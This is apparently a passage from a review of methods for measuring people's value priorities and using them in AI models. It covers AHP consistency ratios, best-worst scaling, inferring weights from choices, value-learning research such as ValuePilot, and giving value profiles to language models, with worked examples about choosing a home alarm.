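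The extra answers make it possible to check whether someone's judgments fit together. If the woman says that privacy is twice as important as safety, and safety four times as important as closeness, then privacy should be eight times as important as closeness. The consistency ratio measures how far the answers depart from this pattern:

CR = (λ - n) / ((n - 1) · RI)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table, which equals n when all the ratios in the table agree with one another and rises as they conflict. RI is the average value of (λ - n)/(n - 1) for random answers, about 0.58 with three values. A consistency ratio of 0 means the answers are perfectly consistent, and analysts usually accept anything below 0.10. If the woman says that privacy is four times as important as closeness instead of eight, her consistency ratio is 0.05, which is acceptable, but if she says two, it rises to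 0.19, which is too high.

Some inconsistency comes from the scale itself. Someone who considers privacy three times as important as safety, and safety four times as important as closeness, would have to rate privacy 12 times as important as closeness to be consistent, but the scale stops at 9.

Van Schaik and Renaud (2025), in *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum*, used AHP to find out what people want from website forms that ask permission to use their data. They first interviewed 13 unemployed people and drew five values from their answers: control, fairness, avoiding uncertainty, avoiding losses and minimising effort. An online survey then asked 102 unemployed and 102 employed people to compare the values in pairs (10 comparisons) and the form features that serve each value (45 comparisons in total).

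Minimising effort was the most important value, followed by avoiding uncertainty and avoiding losses. Control and fairness ranked low, and employment made no difference. The low rank of control surprised the researchers, because consent forms are based on the assumption that people want control over their data. They suggest that people see so many forms and find them so tiring that they have reasonably given up some control.

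Only 27% to 36% of cases met the stricter cut-off for consistency, a consistency ratio below 0.10, depending on which set of comparisons the researchers checked. Between 63% and 69% met the more lenient cut-off of 0.20. The main ranking of the five values uses only the people who met the stricter cut-off, which the reported statistics imply was about 74 of the 204. The more lenient cut-off gave the same pattern, so the order probably does not depend on which one is used. But an assistant also has to serve the roughly two thirds of people whom the main ranking leaves out. Some participants may have answered inconsistently because they got tired, as the survey had 55 comparisons. The values also overlapped, since clear information counted towards both minimising effort and avoiding uncertainty.

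Participants compared the importance of control and fairness with no amounts attached. Even with a perfect consistency ratio, the weights would therefore not show how much control someone would give up to save a minute of reading. To measure that trade-off, a designer would have to describe specific changes for participants to compare, such as going from one accept-all button to a separate choice for each kind of data, and from ten minutes of reading to one.

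### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, people see a small set of items, pick the most and least important, and repeat this for several overlapping sets, without assigning any numbers. According to Sawtooth Software, a typical task has eight to fifteen sets of four or five items. An item's score is the number of times a person picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important, all divided by the number of times it appeared. A value that appears in six sets and is picked as most important in four and least important in none scores 4/6, or 0.67.

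In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere adapted the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), the older questionnaire with named values, to this format. They represented each of the ten values by three of its items, such as "Successful, capable, ambitious" for achievement, and arranged the values in 11 sets of up to six. They randomly assigned members of an Australian online panel to the new version (404 people) or the usual ratings (202 people).

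Benevolence came first and power last in both versions, but the new one separated the values in between more clearly. Universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all averaged 4.36 on the rating scale, which runs from -1 to 7, while their best-worst scores ranged from 0.06 for security to 0.18 for self-direction. The new questionnaire also took 12 minutes less on average, though that must be partly because it asked for 22 choices instead of 57 ratings.

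The researchers also checked whether each value correlated with the everyday behaviours that theory links to it. Raw ratings had 55 significant correlations with behaviours linked to neither the value nor its neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Best-worst scores had 8, and ratings adjusted for each person's average had 7. Best-worst scaling did no better on this test than adjusting the ratings, although the larger best-worst sample would have made stray correlations easier to detect. Lee, Sneddon and colleagues later built a best-worst scale for the 19 refined values in *Testing and extending Schwartz refined value theory using a best-worst scaling approach* (2019).

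The format stops people from giving every value a high mark, but it groups cleanliness, national security and social order into one item, so someone who cares about only one of them has no good answer. People pick one "most" and one "least" in every set, so when all values appear equally often, each person's scores sum to zero and need converting into weights, just as centred ratings do. The questions also don't mention amounts, so picking benevolence over achievement as a guiding principle doesn't show how much success at work someone would give up to help a friend.

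### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people refuse to trade certain values at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that values may be incommensurable, so refusing to divide points between privacy and safety doesn't necessarily mean that a person misunderstood the question.

The refusal may also help to explain why weights respond so little to range. Monat speculates that people resist giving safety a tiny weight, even when the options hardly differ in safety, because it feels like admitting that safety doesn't matter. If so, it could help for an assistant to ask whether a small difference in safety between two alarms would affect the choice, without bringing up how important safety is in general.

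Sometimes people refuse a trade because they have a minimum requirement, such as no cameras in the home. The manual handles this by setting the bottom of a fixed scale at the lowest acceptable level and rejecting any option below it, whatever its other scores. The UK guide similarly drops options that fail a minimum standard before weighting. The manual also mentions multiplying scores, so that a very low score on one value pulls down the whole result, but a plain exclusion is easier for a user to check.

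The assistant has to identify exclusions before eliciting weights, or revise the weights afterwards. If the woman gives swing weights for all three options and then mentions that she has such a rule, the ranges shrink just as they did when the shop stopped selling the camera. If the assistant kept the weights at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it would respect her rule but still leave her with no alarm.

A strict priority is more demanding than a minimum, because any gain in privacy, however small, outweighs any loss on everything else, and other values only break ties. A weighted sum can reproduce this only if privacy differences have a smallest size. On the scale from -1 to +1, the other values can add up to a difference of 2(1 - w) between two options, where w is the privacy weight. If the smallest privacy difference is 0.1, then 0.1w must exceed 2(1 - w), so w must be above 0.952. If it is 0.01, w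 must be above 0.995. It is simpler to compare the options on privacy first and look at the other values only when the options tie.

For the woman, that procedure selects no device, because even the wearable alarm intrudes a little. Someone who says that privacy comes first may not mean that it has strict priority. An assistant can check by asking whether she would accept a tiny loss of privacy for a large gain in safety, such as an alarm that shares her location only after a fall. If she would, she gives privacy a high weight or requires a minimum level of it, but doesn't give it strict priority.

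## Using practice decisions and past choices to set the weights

With swing weights and trade-off questions, people have to think about exchange rates directly. Many people would find it easier to say which alarm they would buy. In practice-based elicitation, people set or revise their weights by working through decisions on example cases. An assistant can also calculate weights from people's choices in practice cases or in the past. These are called inferred weights because they come from what people chose rather than what they reported.

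### Rating, practising and rating again

In Luo and colleagues' ValuePilot study, participants rated six values and then worked through three practice scenarios. In each scenario, they ticked the values that each possible action represented and ranked the actions by how willing they would be to take them. Then they rated the six values again. ValuePilot used the second ratings as the profile for predicting their rankings in 11 further scenarios.

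The researchers intended the practice to familiarise people with the task. They report no comparison of the first and second ratings, so the study gives no evidence on whether practice changed the profiles or made them more accurate. A comparison would also have been hard to interpret because the wording changed. The researchers first asked people to rate "attention" to each value and later to re-score its "importance", though the note about the scale still mentioned attention. Some ratings could have changed because of the new wording rather than the practice.

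Practice probably helps people set their weights. The questionnaire defines fairness in terms of justice, equality and equal rights, which might make people think of courts and elections. In one of the later scenarios, the participant has just poured the last of the orange juice on a hot day and notices a housemate watching. The possible actions include sharing it, playing rock-paper-scissors for it and drinking it all. A few cases like this show people what a high rating for fairness would commit them to at home. Ranking the actions also makes them face conflicts between values, because they have to put one action first.

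The examples can also distort the answers. Suppose the older woman practises on three cases about falls and burglaries. Safety will be on her mind when she rates her values again, and she may raise its rating to a level that suits those cases but not a decision about who can read her medical records. Luo and colleagues also gave participants sample interpretations. One was that someone who stays at home to read on a good weekend may do so out of ambition. This could teach a participant who reads for pleasure which values the researchers expect to go with which actions.

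People also like to be consistent. Participants were supposed to let their stated values guide their rankings, and afterwards they could adjust their value ratings to fit those rankings. This would make the ratings and rankings agree more closely without making either better at predicting what the person would do at home.

A researcher could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to three groups. One would practise on cases about safety, another would practise on cases about fairness, and the third would do an unrelated task. All three would then repeat their ratings. If the first two groups gave different ratings, the examples would have shaped the answers. If both groups' ratings predicted held-out choices (choices not used in setting the weights) better than the third group's did, practice would have helped despite that influence.

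### Evidence on practice from other fields

*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), a consumer research paper, found that making choices, particularly difficult ones, helped people's preferences stabilise in an unfamiliar domain. This is a reason to use practice cases in which values really conflict, rather than easy ones. But stable preferences are not necessarily accurate, since a person can settle on a rule that happened to suit the first few cases.

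Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008) addressed this worry in *Learning Design Contingent Valuation*. In contingent valuation, economists ask people whether they would pay a given price for something that has no market, such as an environmental improvement. The researchers tested whether people have well-formed preferences from the start, discover them through repetition, or anchor on an arbitrary first price and then answer consistently with it. The results favoured discovery through repetition. Anchoring on the first price, which earlier surveys had often found, faded as people gained experience with the task. So practice can reduce the influence of an arbitrary starting point, at least when people repeat the same kind of question. The study does not establish whether three household scenarios are enough for six values.

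Medicine has the most direct evidence on whether such exercises change decisions. A patient choosing between treatments may use a decision aid, which is a leaflet or website that sets out the options. Many of these aids include a values-clarification exercise, in which the patient might rate how much each benefit and harm matters or weigh them against each other. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) updated their earlier reviews and pooled the trials in *Clarifying Values*. The exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' stated values by about four percentage points, and patients also felt less conflicted about their decisions. Exercises based on multi-criteria decision analysis, which combine weights and scores much as a weighted sum does, matched choices to values better than other kinds did.

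Four points is a small effect, but worthwhile for an exercise that takes little effort. It is also hard to tell whether patients changed their choices to fit their values or their stated values to fit their choices. A patient who has just rated avoiding surgery as very important may decline surgery to be consistent, and this would count as a match in the trial. The finding is still encouraging for an assistant, because showing people what their weights imply seems to be part of why these exercises work.

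### Inferring weights from choices

Each choice rules out some weight profiles. With the action scores used at the start, the camera scores 0.3 higher than the wearable alarm on both safety and family closeness, and 0.5 lower on privacy. If the woman chooses the wearable alarm, 0.5 times her privacy weight must be more than 0.3 times the sum of her other two weights. The three weights add up to 1, so her privacy weight must be above 0.375. Suppose she also prefers the wearable alarm to no device. The alarm scores 0.9 higher than no device on safety and 0.5 lower on privacy, so her safety weight must be more than five ninths of her privacy weight. This is possible only if her privacy weight is below 0.643, so the two choices together place it between 0.375 and 0.643.

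This reasoning assumes that she never makes a mistake or changes her mind. A logistic model allows for both by predicting the probability of each choice:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(-D)), where D = Σⱼ βⱼ · (sⱼ(a) - sⱼ(b))

Here s stands for the action scores and βⱼ is the coefficient for value j. When D is 0, the model gives each option a 50% probability, and as D increases, so does the predicted probability that the person chooses a. A program searches for the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable.

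Dividing the coefficients by their sum gives the weights. The sum measures how closely the person's choices follow the scores. Suppose option a is ahead by 0.2 on the weighted sum. If the coefficients add up to 5, the predicted chance that the person chooses it is 73%. Doubling every coefficient leaves the weights unchanged but raises that chance to 88%.

Suppose the woman makes 30 practice decisions, ten on each of three kinds of pair. Within each kind, the products vary but the score differences stay the same. The third kind includes a camera that sends pictures only to an emergency service, so it does nothing for family closeness. These numbers are invented.

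| Wearable alarm against | Safety difference | Privacy difference | Closeness difference | Times she chose the wearable | D (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera with family video | -0.3 | 0.5 | -0.3 | 7 of 10 | 0.85 |
| No device | 0.9 | -0.5 | 0 | 9 of 10 | 2.20 |
| Camera without family video | -0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 1.39 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the odds, for example ln(7/3) = 0.85. The first and third rows differ only in family closeness, so 0.3 times its coefficient equals 1.39 - 0.85 = 0.54, which makes the coefficient 1.80. Solving the other two rows gives 5.97 for safety and 6.36 for privacy. Dividing each coefficient by the sum of all three gives weights of 0.42 for safety, 0.45 for privacy and 0.13 for family closeness.

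Changing one of her 30 decisions could have removed family closeness from her profile. If she had chosen the wearable alarm eight times instead of seven in the first row, the first and third rows would match and her weight for family closeness would be 0.

A rough calculation for two values shows how many choices an assistant needs when each choice gains 0.5 on one value and loses 0.5 on the other. If the woman is close to indifferent every time and her coefficients are known to add up to 10, the standard error of a weight after n choices is about 0.2/√n. For weights of 0.40 and 0.45 to be two standard errors apart, the assistant needs 64 choices, or 256 if she is half as consistent. These are best cases, and more values would require more choices.

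Rankings provide more information per scenario. Ranking four actions amounts to three choices: the best of four, the best of the remaining three, and the better of the last two. The 11 main scenarios in the ValuePilot study have four to six actions each and give 43 such choices per person, which might be enough for a rough estimate of six weights. Three practice scenarios of the same size would give only 9 to 15 choices, so it was sensible to let people revise their own ratings instead of calculating weights from the practice rankings.

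The assistant learns most from choices where it gives both options about even odds. If it already expects the woman to pick one option 99% of the time, watching her do so adds very little. A log of past decisions tends to contain mostly easy cases, but practice cases can be made difficult on purpose. If someone makes the expected choice every time, the estimates can grow without limit, because larger coefficients always fit a little better. The usual remedy is to penalise large coefficients or to start from an initial estimate. The woman's own importance ratings could serve as that estimate, and her choices would then gradually correct it.

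Sometimes repeating a choice can't separate the weights of two values, however many answers are collected. The camera with family video differs from the wearable alarm by 0.3 on both safety and family closeness, so choices between them depend on those two weights only through their sum. The same choices would fit a woman who cares only about safety and privacy as well as one who cares only about family closeness and privacy. The pair with the emergency-service camera is needed because its two options differ in safety but not in closeness.

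Past purchases may also reflect price or habit more than values. Practice cases can hold these factors constant, but people don't have to live with the results of hypothetical choices. Both kinds of inference also depend on the action scores. If the woman finds cameras much less intrusive than the assistant's score of -0.6 suggests, her willingness to have one will lead the assistant to set her privacy weight too low.

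### Correcting choices with written reasons

People's explanations of their choices may reveal which of several values mattered. Someone who installs solar panels may want to protect the environment, save money, do both or do neither. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and tests a method that combines choices with written reasons.

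Liscio and colleagues used a survey from 2020 in which the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked 1,376 people about its energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six policy options and could explain in writing why they gave points to an option. 876 people wrote 3,229 explanations, and four annotators had labelled the values expressed in these. The researchers kept the five most frequent values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

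The method starts with a table of which values each option serves. An option counts as serving a value if at least 20 explanations across the whole survey mentioned that value for that option. A value's score is the sum of the points a participant gave to all the options that serve it. In the researchers' example, a participant gives six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points.

| Policy option | Points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
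|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipality takes the lead | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Residents do it themselves | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The market decides | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Become a major energy supplier | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Importance score | 100 | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |

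Cost-effectiveness comes first, followed by cooperation, nature, leadership and self-determination. Liscio and colleagues use only this order. The scores are not exchange rates between values, because the table records only whether an option serves a value, not how much, and cannot show that an option violates one.

The table largely determines the result. All six options serve cost-effectiveness, so it scores 100 however a participant divides the points, and it came first or tied for first for everyone. If a participant had no priorities and spread the points evenly, cost-effectiveness would score 100, nature 83, cooperation 67 and the other two values 50 each, because these values appear in six, five, four, three and three rows respectively. The researchers' average ranking from choices alone has the same order. That ranking may therefore reflect how many options each value was linked to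 more than what the residents of Súdwest-Fryslân cared about.

The method uses each participant's written reasons to correct the table for that participant. It relies on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's principle that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. A value that influenced a deliberate choice should therefore appear in the explanation. Suppose the participant above explains the 30 points for the market by mentioning only leadership. This conflicts with the ranking, which puts cost-effectiveness, cooperation and nature above leadership. The method treats those three values as irrelevant to this person's choice of the market option and removes them from that row. Cost-effectiveness falls to 70 and cooperation to 50, while nature stays at 70 because it was not in the row. Leadership, still at 60, moves from fourth place to third.

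A similar correction compares a person's explanations with each other. If someone supports the municipality because of leadership and the residents' option because of self-determination, the method removes self-determination from the first row and leadership from the second. A last step breaks ties in favour of values the person mentioned at least once. The full method applies the comparison between explanations first, then the correction against the ranking, then the tie-break. On average, it removed about five of the table's 21 links per participant.

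The corrections treat the omission of a reason as evidence, which is risky. A busy participant may write down the first reason that comes to mind and leave out two others. People may also choose by intuition and find a respectable reason afterwards, as some moral psychologists believe. Of the 1,376 participants, 500 gave no explanation, so the method can use only their points.

#### What the system would ask

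When a person's reasons conflict with their choices, either the person is inconsistent or the system has misread their explanation. Liscio and colleagues propose asking the people whose reasons and choices conflict most whether the system has labelled the values in their explanations correctly. If it has, the person could reflect on the conflict, change their points or add another reason.

The size of a disagreement is the Kemeny distance between two rankings of the values, one based only on the points and the other on how often the explanations mention each value. Each pair of values in opposite orders adds 2, and each pair tied in only one ranking adds 1. With five values, the distance can range from 0 to 20, and it averaged 8 in this survey.

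The researchers simulated the exchange without asking any participants. They revealed the annotators' existing labels for the selected people and used them to train a language model to label the remaining explanations. Each round selected 39 people. Choosing those with the largest disagreements worked no better than choosing people at random, either for labelling the explanations or for estimating the rankings. This may be partly because the method often selected people who had written little. Their explanations produce rankings full of ties, which differ greatly from a ranking based on points but give a model little to learn from.

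In a real assistant, the question could still help the person who answers it. The simulation measured how fast the model improved for everyone but didn't test whether people would revise their choices or feel better understood.

#### How well the method did

Two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' points and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. The full method matched their judgments 2.64 times as often as the ranking from choices alone. Ranking values by how often a person mentioned them did nearly as well, so the points added little to the explanations.

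This result depends on a small and selective comparison. Both evaluators judged 269 of the pairs but agreed on only 122 (45%), and the figure of 2.64 comes from those 122. The researchers had picked pairs on which their methods disagreed, which makes the differences between methods look larger than they would on ordinary pairs. Most importantly, the evaluators had read the explanations, so a method that gives priority to explanations was likely to match them. The study shows that the method comes closer to how an informed reader would interpret a person, but nobody asked the people themselves whether they would accept that interpretation.

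An assistant could improve on the shared starting table by asking each user which values they see in each option. Luo and colleagues collected this information with tick boxes. Cost-effectiveness would then not rank first by default for a participant who never ticked it.

### Learning weights from sequences of actions

So far each choice has been considered separately, but many decisions only make sense as part of a sequence. A firefighter who stops to prepare equipment while people are waiting for rescue may seem to care little about saving them, even though the preparation makes a later rescue safer. A model that scored each action separately would underestimate how much the firefighter values saving people.

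In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) deal with this by scoring whole sequences. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by collecting rewards. The reward at each step is normally one number, but in their method it is a vector with one component per value. For a driver choosing a route, each stretch of road has a score for efficiency (less time) and one for sustainability (less fuel). Adding the vectors along a route gives its total score on each value, and a weighted sum using the driver's weights combines these totals into one number.

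In the researchers' example, a route through the city centre scores -1.8 on efficiency and -2.0 on sustainability, while a motorway scores -2.1 and -1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets 2 × (-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6 for the city and 2 × (-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4 for the motorway. The driver takes the motorway, even though it is slower and efficiency has the larger weight, because the fuel saving more than makes up for the lost time.

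The researchers infer the weights from behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from actions to the rewards that would explain them. The program starts with trial weights and calculates how often someone with those weights would take each action in each situation. It then compares these frequencies with the observed ones and adjusts the weights until the two match. For example, if the person takes fuel-saving roads more often than predicted, the program raises the weight for sustainability.

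Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents whose true weights they had set. Simulated firefighters weighed professionalism, meaning good and safe practice, against proximity, meaning saving as many people as possible even at great risk. The program recovered all six pairs of weights to within 0.002, even when it first had to learn the scores for each value from 10,000 comparisons of how much better one action sequence served the value than another.

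In the second test, simulated drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. The program reproduced their routes perfectly but did not always recover their weights. For one driver, whose true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67 in that order, it estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. It gave some weight to sustainability even though the driver did not care about fuel. Quick roads on this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save only time chooses much the same routes as one who wants to save both.

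The estimated weights still predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between random pairs of routes. The error would hardly matter for an assistant that only plans routes on the same roads, but it would matter on roads where quicker routes use more fuel. Between two equally comfortable routes, this driver always takes the quicker one. An assistant using the estimated weights would choose the slower one whenever its advantage on sustainability is more than about three times its disadvantage on efficiency, measured on the model's scales. An assistant could catch the mistake by offering the driver a few choices between a quick route that uses a lot of fuel and a slow one that uses little.

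Human users would be much harder to learn from than these agents. The program had access to the agents' complete decision rules, so the tests don't show how many observed journeys it would need. The agents also followed their values consistently, used other considerations only to break ties, and defined each value the same way the program did. A person may take the same road every day out of habit, and the program would have to treat this as a preference for comfort, speed or saving fuel.

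## Turning the weights into an AI system's choice

An assistant that has a user's weights still needs scores for the possible actions and a rule for combining those scores with the weights. ValuePilot scores actions with a trained network and combines the scores and weights with a fixed formula. Other researchers give the user's profile to a language model and have it write the answer without computing an explicit sum.

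### Scoring the actions

To train the network, Luo and colleagues needed many scored actions. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, a set of values and had it generate household scenes that involved those values without naming them. A scene about safety and curiosity might offer a choice between something familiar and something unknown. GPT-4 then listed ten actions the main character could take and scored each on every value in the set. In a separate session, the researchers gave it the scenes and actions without the original instructions, had it identify the values, and discarded any item where the two answers differed. Four reviewers with backgrounds in AI and psychology then removed implausible actions and inconsistent scores, leaving 11,938 scenes with 100,255 actions.

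The network takes the scenario and the action as text input and produces a score between -1 and +1 for each of the six values. It also scores the scenario itself to estimate which values are at stake.

On test data, 66.7% of the network's scores fell within 0.2 of the reference score and 40% within 0.05, with a mean absolute error of 0.19. The best of four language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got 51.6% of its scores within 0.2 and had a mean error of 0.24. But the reference scores originally came from GPT-4, and only the network had trained on thousands of them, so part of its lead may come from learning how GPT-4 uses the scale. Luo and colleagues also describe this as a test of recognising values in scenarios, so the error for actions could differ.

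An error of 0.19 in a single score can change the assistant's choice even when the weights are correct. With weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for privacy and 0.2 for family closeness, the camera scored 0.28 and the wearable alarm 0.22. If the network gave the camera 0.61 for safety instead of 0.8, the camera's total would fall to 0.185 and the assistant would choose the wearable alarm. Errors that affect all the options alike do less damage, since underrating the safety of both devices by the same amount leaves the gap between their totals unchanged. But each action has six scores, and if their errors were independent, all six errors would be within 0.2 for only about 9% of actions.

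### Combining scores with ratings

The user's importance ratings first go through the S-shaped formula described earlier, and the transformed ratings, written p′, later serve as the weights. The formula gives low-rated values little weight and leaves only small differences between high-rated ones. A value rated 1 gets only 4% more weight than one rated 0.8, while a value rated 0.5 gets more than ten times the weight of one rated 0.2.

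Luo and colleagues assume that people avoid extreme ratings, and they cite a 1908 paper on stimulus strength and habit formation as support. That paper is weak evidence about how people fill in a rating scale. The study's 40 participants spread their ratings widely, so the flattening at the top may have affected them less than it would affect users who rate nearly everything highly.

The next step adjusts each action score s according to how well its size matches the user's rating:

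dⱼ(a) = 1 - | |sⱼ(a)| - p′ⱼ |

rⱼ(a) = 0.3 · dⱼ(a) + 0.7 · sⱼ(a)

The match term d is 1 when the size of the score, |s|, equals the transformed rating, and it falls as the difference between them grows. It is therefore high when an action strongly affects a value the user prizes or leaves alone a value the user doesn't care about. But |s| drops the sign, so an action that completely violates a prized value also counts as an excellent match. The table gives the adjusted score r.

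| Action score | Value rated 1 | Value rated 0.5 | Value rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 (full violation) | -0.40 | -0.55 | -0.70 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| +1 (full support) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Before weighting, violating a prized value therefore scores higher (-0.4) than violating an unimportant one (-0.7). The weights mostly correct this problem, because a value rated 0 gets a weight of only 0.007. But they can't correct the imbalance within the prized value, where fully supporting it gains 1 point over a neutral action and fully violating it loses only 0.4.

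This can change the choice. Suppose the older woman gives safety and privacy the highest possible rating and family closeness a 0, and the scenario is equally relevant to safety and privacy. The original action scores then give the following totals.

| Action | Safety, before and after adjustment | Privacy, before and after adjustment | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8, 0.80 | -0.6, -0.24 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
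| Wearable alarm | 0.5, 0.50 | -0.1, -0.04 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| No device | -0.4, -0.16 | 0.4, 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The adjustment makes the assistant buy a camera for a woman who gave privacy the highest rating. Comparing p′ with s instead of |s| would fix this, because the adjusted scores for a value rated 1 would then stay almost equal to the original scores.

There is some evidence that the match term helps. When Luo and colleagues removed it, the similarity between ValuePilot's rankings and their participants' rankings fell from 73.2% to 68.9%. Perhaps people who rank household actions pay more attention to what an action offers than to what it sacrifices. But the researchers chose the figure of 0.3 because it gave the best match with human choices in their experiments, so some of the benefit may come from tuning. Testing the version that keeps the sign would show whether ignoring it helps.

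The system then multiplies each adjusted score by a factor for how relevant the value is to the scenario:

1 / (1 + e^(-|rⱼ(scenario)|))

Here r(scenario) is the scenario's own score after the same adjustment. Since it lies between -1 and 1, the factor lies between 0.5 and 0.73. A value with no bearing on the situation keeps at least half its score, and the most relevant value counts at most 46% more. This correction is small, given that the system uses one set of ratings for situations as different as an orange juice shortage and a burglary.

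### Comparing the actions in pairs

To rank the actions, ValuePilot uses PROMETHEE, a method from decision analysis that Brans and Vincke described in 1985. It compares every action with every other action on each value, and then combines the results. In Luo and colleagues' version, the preference for action a over action b on value j is

Vⱼ(a, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(-(rⱼ(a) - rⱼ(b))))

where r now includes the relevance factor. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead for a gives more than 0.5. The overall preference is the weighted sum of these numbers:

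P(a, b) = Σⱼ p′ⱼ · Vⱼ(a, b)

Finally, each action a gets a net flow, the average of P(a, b) - P(b, a) over all other actions b. The action with the highest net flow ranks first.

This looks quite different from adding up weighted scores, but it gives nearly the same ranking. Write x for the difference rⱼ(a) - rⱼ(b). Then Vⱼ(a, b) - Vⱼ(b, a) equals tanh(x/2), which is very close to x/2 when x is small. If we replace it with x/2, the net flow of action a among N actions becomes

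φ(a) ≈ N / (2(N - 1)) · (S(a) - S̄)

where S(a) = Σⱼ p′ⱼ · rⱼ(a) is the action's weighted sum and S̄ is the average of S over all the actions. The ranking by net flow is then the ranking by weighted sum.

Score differences in ValuePilot are fairly small. Adjusted scores for one value differ by at most 1.4 points, and the relevance factor reduces this to about 1.02. At a difference x of 1.02, tanh(x/2) is 0.47 and x/2 is 0.51, a gap of 8%. At a difference of 0.5, the gap is 2%. The pairwise step can therefore reverse the order of two actions only when their weighted sums are close, and it then slightly favours an action with several moderate advantages over one with a single large advantage.

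Luo and colleagues tried other ranking methods in place of PROMETHEE. The similarity to people's rankings was 73.2% with PROMETHEE and 72.9% with AHP, a difference smaller than the margins of error. It was 68.2% with TOPSIS, which ranks options by how close they come to an ideal one, and 67.1% with multiattribute utility theory. The last figure is surprising because multiattribute utility theory usually means a weighted sum. Given the algebra above, the six-point gap between it and PROMETHEE probably comes from how the researchers prepared the scores for each method, not from the pairwise comparisons. A designer could use the sum of the adjusted scores and lose very little. A sum is also easier to explain to a user, and an action's total does not change when another action is added.

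### Giving the profile to a language model

A language model can take a value profile as part of its instructions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared several ways of using profiles to answer requests for advice. They wanted the replies to express the user's priorities and did not try to predict what the user would choose. They picked 152 of their 959 questionnaire profiles that differed as much as possible from one another. A language model wrote 1,501 requests for advice in which two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle conflict.

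One version of the system received no information about the user, and another received the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. A third had the full profile in its prompt, with a label for each of the 19 values showing how much the user prioritised it. A fourth had the targeted prompt, which named only the two values the relevance formula selected and relevant values to play down.

The other methods changed what happens inside the model. In activation steering, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity on texts that express a value and on texts that don't, then added the difference to the model's activity as it wrote its reply. They also trained a small set of extra parameters for each value, using pairs of replies in which the preferred reply expressed the value and the other did not.

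The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. An automatic judge rated how strongly each reply expressed each relevant value, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile. Another judge rated each reply's logic from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Rank correlation with the profile | Logic rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
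| Demographics | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Targeted prompt and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Targeted prompt and training | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographics added almost nothing, which fits the earlier survey finding that a person's group is a poor predictor of their ratings. The targeted prompt worked better than the full profile, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model, showed the same pattern (0.35 against 0.21). An assistant may therefore do better to select the relevant values first than to paste in all 19. However, part of the gain probably came from the instruction to play down some values, which only the targeted prompt contained.

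The gains were uneven. Although users all answered the same questionnaire, replies were the closest match for those who most valued care for others and tolerance, and the poorest match for those who most valued power, achievement or resources. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the second group is harder to serve because the model tends by default to give kind and cautious advice.

Human readers noticed only a small effect. In a check with 51 people, the targeted prompt raised ratings of the selected values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale and left ratings of the other values unchanged. Individual ratings by people and the automatic judge correlated at 0.48. The check did not include steered or trained models, so the two highest correlations in the table are based only on the judge's ratings. People did rate the trained model's replies for logic and gave them 3.88, which suggests that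 the judge scored them too low.

Chen and Shen (2026) argue in *Value Alignment Tax* that aligning a model with one value can shift its other values, and that researchers seldom measure these shifts. A designer who trains a model to favour privacy should also check its scores on safety and family closeness.

### Do models given values behave like people who hold them?

Advice that mentions the right values could still lead to behaviour unlike that of people who hold those values. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told each of seven language models to imagine being a person who greatly values one thing, such as power, and gave it a short description of that value. The models then filled in a values questionnaire and five others, on donations to different causes, a charity game with money at stake, helping, personality and everyday acts. The researchers combined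 the answers from ten such prompts into a simulated population, calculated how each value correlated with each behaviour, and compared the results with correlations from studies of people.

The two sets of correlations were fairly similar. The correlation between them averaged 0.46 for the weakest model and 0.68 for the best. Across models, it was highest for the charity game (0.78) and lowest for helping (0.39), where one model's correlation was slightly below zero.

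This measure compares the pattern of correlations and ignores their size. Suppose helping correlates 0.2 with benevolence and -0.1 with power among people, but 0.8 and -0.4 in the simulated population. The patterns match perfectly, but the simulated people follow their values far more closely than real ones do. A model told to imagine someone who "greatly values" power could easily exaggerate in this way. The models also only reported behaviour on questionnaires, and they may have learned the expected answers from published psychology.

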